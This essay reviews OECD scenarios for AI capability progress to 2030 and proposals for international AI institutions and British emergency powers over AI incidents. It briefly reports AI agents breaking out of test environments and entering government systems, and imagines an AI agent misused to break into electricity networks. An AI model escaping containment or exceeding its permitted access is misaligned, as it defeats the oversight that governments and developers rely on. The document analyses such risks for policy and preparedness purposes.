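In the "Progress Continues" scenario, AI carries out many month-long professional projects in digital settings, with people setting only the goals and limits. The scenario resembles Moore's law, under which chip power doubled about every two years for five decades. Hobbs and colleagues use estimates that suggest developers could train models with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030. Such a training run might draw 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all data centres in the United States used. The main counterargument is that more computing power may not enable AI to keep learning on the job.

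In the **Progress Accelerates** scenario, AI speeds up the development of better AI and matches people in most or all cognitive abilities, although robots still lag. The precedent is DNA sequencing, where new methods made the cost fall at an increasing rate. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants helped developers complete tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI, though they believed it had helped them. Even large gains in programming might not matter much if researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas.

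Each scenario also has two variants in which abilities improve unevenly, much like the "mediocre futures" of 2024. For example, "Forgetful AI" reasons well but cannot retain what it learns, and "Digital-Only AI" barely improves at physical tasks. AGI and superintelligence are the two variants of Progress Accelerates.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the differences by extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. For software tasks, they start from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The figures below for December 2026 come from applying their rules starting in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

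| Scenario | Rule | December 2026 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 9 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | A doubling every seven months | 11 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | 13 hours | More than a month |

The days in the last column are 24 hours long, so a 24-day task is about 580 hours of work, or more than three months at 40 hours a week. That is far more than the "roughly a month" in the description of Progress Continues. An annex also gives GPT-5's task length as 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes.

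Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up "relatively arbitrary", and the result is very sensitive to it. A speed-up of 30% per doubling would bring the Progress Accelerates scenario forward to 2027, and one of 3% would delay it until 2034. The formula also breaks down if extended far enough, because when the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, an infinite number of doublings fits into 70 months. They avoid this by stopping at tasks that take one month.

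### Surveys, scenarios and likelihood

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but do not say how probable a scenario must be to count as plausible, so one with a 3% chance and one with a 40% chance could both qualify. Readers also cannot assume that each scenario has a 25% chance, because the four do not cover every possibility and one can follow another. For instance, AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

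The interviews provide a rough ranking of the scenarios. When asked what they expected by 2030, the experts described levels of performance that match Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though they accepted that a much wider range was possible. But the authors chose the nine interviewees for their expertise, and one of them, Russell, also co-chaired the group that reviewed the scenarios. Because the sample was not random, a margin of error cannot be calculated. The same is true of the 2023 survey, and adding more members chosen in the same way would not change this.

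Probability forecasts, like those the OECD planned with Hypermind, are easier to check than scenarios with no probabilities attached, because the probabilities can be compared with how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen.

Adding detail makes a scenario more useful for testing policies but less likely to come true. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off, and adds questions about security, adoption, jobs and international cooperation. If continued progress and close cooperation were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of both would be 25%. Hobbs and colleagues describe little besides capabilities, so their scenarios are broader and easier to compare with events.

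### The scenarios and AI in December 2026

AI capabilities did not plateau at their 2025 level. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well above the 4.6-hour limit in the Progress Stalls scenario. Task length is less useful for distinguishing the other three scenarios, since their rules give 9, 11 and 13 hours for that month and diverge widely only later.

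In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. This description was already cautious in 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school pupils' contest in which every problem is new to the entrants. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which proposes many algorithms, tests them and improves the best, had also found new solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. Some experts interviewed for the scenarios thought that current designs fundamentally limited AI's creativity. These results, which Hobbs and colleagues themselves report, count against that view, at least where a computer can check the answer.

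Hobbs and colleagues expected mathematics to improve fastest, because a computer can check the answers and developers can use them for training. Even in one variant of Progress Stalls, theorem provers improve but are no use for other work. Progress in other fields is therefore better evidence of a general advance. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

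For digital work, 2026 best fits Progress Accelerates, the scenario in which one would expect a jump ahead of the trend. Progress Continues would fit if the jump proves temporary, while Progress Slows would require a sharp change of direction. None of this evidence concerns robots, so digital abilities could still advance much faster than physical ones. Progress could still level off before 2030, but systems would by then be much more capable than those of 2025.

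The capability scores also do not measure whether people can trust a capable system to stay within its limits, which matters when it works for long periods without supervision. The experts interviewed for the scenarios pointed out that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice, so two systems with the same scores could have very different levels of oversight.

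## International institutions and preparation for AI crises

According to his OECD profile, Hobbs's work for the organisation included advice on international regulatory cooperation. None of the papers published under his name designs an international body or an emergency procedure. The closest is the 2022 preprint, which briefly mentions the leverage of international organisations.

Two works by people with professional ties to Hobbs are more specific. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of that preprint, co-wrote a 2023 paper on what such organisations might do, though Hobbs was not among its eleven authors. In 2025 Tommy Shaffer Shane, then director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a post Hobbs later took, wrote a report on how Britain should prepare for an AI emergency.

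### Four models of an international institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, argues for international governance mainly because a country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. It adds that governments hesitate to burden an industry they expect to bring national power, so each may regulate less than it would if the others regulated too. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee. The paper outlines four institutions and leaves open whether they should be new or grow out of existing bodies.

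A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its weakness was that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas the climate panel's most recent assessment had drawn on 14,000 papers. Experts nominated by governments are also more exposed to political pressure when they have no established discipline behind them. Even so, this model has come closest to existing. More than 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report, to which the OECD scenarios contributed, and over thirty governments nominated its advisory panel, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026).

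An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. The mildest form of checking would be for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger option is to monitor whether countries adopt good rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The most intrusive is to inspect large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. States could press others to join by refusing AI products from places that lack certification, as they already do with flights.

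Inspectors would struggle to keep up as AI training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If inspectors watched only training runs above a certain size, a developer could match the performance of a run at that threshold four years later with a hundredth of the computing power, and the inspectors would miss it. They could lower the threshold, but then they would have far more developers to watch.

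A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it, as Gavi does with vaccines. It could also reward countries that accept safety rules, or give defenders early access to a powerful model to repair critical infrastructure. But a general-purpose system that helps defenders find security flaws can also help attackers, so wider access also spreads the danger. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would help countries much if they lack the infrastructure and trained people to use it.

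The last institutional model is an AI Safety Project, a shared research centre with its own computing power, similar to the particle physics laboratory CERN. It would need access to models that AI companies guard, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies. Some of the work needs only limited access. Researchers can develop tests of a model through the ordinary customer interface. Studying a model's internal workings requires the model itself, but an older one will often do.

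Some of these institutions need much broader agreement than others. A few governments could fund a safety project or a scientific panel, and the work would be useful even if no others joined. Standards for the most dangerous systems achieve much less if a country that builds those systems rejects the standards. A small group of like-minded states can decide faster, but Ho and colleagues warn that it may then find it harder to persuade other states to join.

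### The Centre's plan for an AI emergency

Shaffer Shane's report, which the Centre published in September 2025, assumes that international controls of this kind will not arrive in time. He told TIME that preparing for emergencies means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". The report therefore deals mainly with what officials could do once something goes wrong, rather than with the design of models. It makes 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped to see in Britain's long-delayed AI bill.

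According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre modelled its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. The plan's four objectives are to anticipate threats, prevent known ones, rehearse a response that includes the leading AI companies, and have strong legal powers when an incident happens.

An imagined case shows how the main proposals would work together. A criminal group uses an AI agent from an American company to break into the control systems of British electricity networks, and the company's security staff notice the group's account on a Monday morning.

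1. **The company reports the incident.** Without a legal duty it might simply close the account, and the group could carry on with another developer's model while the network operators knew nothing.
2. **The government compels information.** Officials need to know which networks the agent entered, how it got past the safeguards, and whether other customers could do the same. The company's lawyers may advise against answering, because the answers could reveal trade secrets or help someone sue. An emergency power would settle the matter within hours.
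3. **The government restricts access.** If the trick works for every customer, closing accounts one by one is too slow. Officials could direct the company to switch off the agent's ability to operate other computers or, if that failed, to withdraw the model until engineers had repaired it.

In 2025 the government could have asked for cooperation but had no power to compel it. Shaffer Shane warned that ministers might try to use much older emergency laws and find that they had no effect.

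The third step is the least certain to work. If the criminals are abroad, cutting off customers in Britain would not stop them, so the company would have to withdraw the model everywhere. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download and run it), nobody can recall the copies. The network operators may also be using the same model to find and repair the weaknesses. A sensible order would exempt the operators and expire after a few days unless ministers renewed it.

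The plan also helps only if there is time between the first sign and the worst harm, which is plausible for a cyberattack that takes days to prepare but much less so for a pathogen designed months earlier with a model's help. The first two steps are worthwhile in either case, because they require few resources and the information is useful even if the restriction fails.

### Britain's reach over foreign companies

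The government has not introduced the AI bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October 2026 that it was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that most of the gaps the Centre had identified were still open. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's deployment. The committee went further than the Centre by recommending a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It noted that AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and entered government systems.

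According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), British ministers want to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to establish common international standards before introducing a dedicated AI law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

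Some of the powers may instead come through the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Separately, a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres if an AI system threatened lives or national security, according to Okoone's *MPs propose establishing a legal "kill switch" for rogue AI systems*. A shutdown order would not affect a model that a company runs in Texas and offers to British customers over the internet, because it would work only on machines in Britain.

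Parliament can pass a law that claims authority over foreign companies, but whether they obey depends on what they would lose by refusing. Most leading AI developers are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain can fine their local subsidiaries or bar them from its market, and a company may comply to keep its access. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, hope for a "London Effect", in which British rules shape what companies do elsewhere. They propose that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and keep a power to act directly in emergencies, limited to systems with "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

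Reynolds's worry about losing access is a reasonable objection to some of the committee's proposals but a poor one to the core of the Centre's. A requirement to prove a model safe before release delays every product, and a company might well launch in Britain last or not at all. A duty to report serious incidents and answer questions in an emergency requires almost no work in a normal year, so a company that left the British market over it would give up steady revenue to avoid a rare inconvenience.

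Britain currently relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, and Cavanaugh and Singer report that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Companies are most likely to withhold cooperation when an incident is embarrassing, which is when officials need it.

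### When an incident becomes an international matter

Other countries' electricity networks may use the same equipment as the network in the imagined attack, so their governments would want to know about it by Monday afternoon. The Future Society notes that California, New York and the European Union already require AI incident reports, but adds that "reporting is not response". A report to a Californian agency would help a network operator in Leeds only if someone passed it on.

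Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread across borders, or it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Declaring an international emergency is a separate, later decision.

The questions apply quite well to AI. The attack on the electricity networks would qualify because it is serious and could be repeated abroad. An agent that escapes from a test environment and harms nobody would be unusual rather than serious, but other developers with similar models could face the same failure. It would also qualify, and should, because a near miss reveals a danger without causing harm.

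It makes sense to keep notifying separate from acting, with a low threshold for telling other governments and a much higher one for joint restrictions. Suppose governments receive 1,000 incident reports a year and two of them are the beginning of a crisis. A trigger that catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the others produces about 20 false alarms. Two timely warnings are worth 20 unnecessary phone calls, but shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use 20 times without need would itself be a disaster, and after the first few shutdowns nobody would comply.

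A known weakness of the health rules is that a government may prefer to hide an outbreak. The problem is worse with AI. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 before the Soviet Union announced the accident, but a failure inside an AI company's data centre releases nothing that other countries could measure. The first people to know are usually the company's employees, so an international rule would have to require companies as well as governments to report, and protect staff who report when their employer does not.

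### Cooperation before and after a disaster

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, once inaction is clearly too harmful. There is some historical support for this, as governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl and revised the International Health Regulations after the 2003 SARS outbreak.

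But other cases fit the pattern less well. Governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, although they agreed to binding cuts only afterwards. COVID-19 was a far larger shock than SARS, but in its first months many countries banned exports of masks and other medical supplies, and the WHO's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. An AI disaster could divide governments even more sharply if one of them suspected that a rival had caused it on purpose.

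The response to a crisis seems to depend on how much is ready when it comes. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, technical experts in different countries could deal with each other directly, outside ordinary diplomacy. Chatham House sees such channels as both an emergency tool and a foundation for longer-term governance. They are cheap, and officials who already have each other's phone numbers lose less time. The Centre's exercises would serve the same purpose within Britain. The argument that only a crisis will produce cooperation is therefore, if anything, a reason to draft the rules and test the channels now.

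In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help prepare in this way. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Hobbs and his co-authors had recommended in general terms in 2022 that risky technologies be delayed, and these tools would make a delay possible without committing anyone to one now. The request is modest, and the people making it would notice early if the systems were getting out of hand. But the tools will be of little use if the major developers' governments do not let anyone check whether the tools are being used.

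Britain's G20 presidency is the next real opportunity. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using it to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either can block a text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed that nations rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The principle's main weakness as a rule is that hardly any government would object to it. A duty to notify other governments of a serious incident within 24 hours would sound much less ambitious, but everyone could see whether a country had complied.
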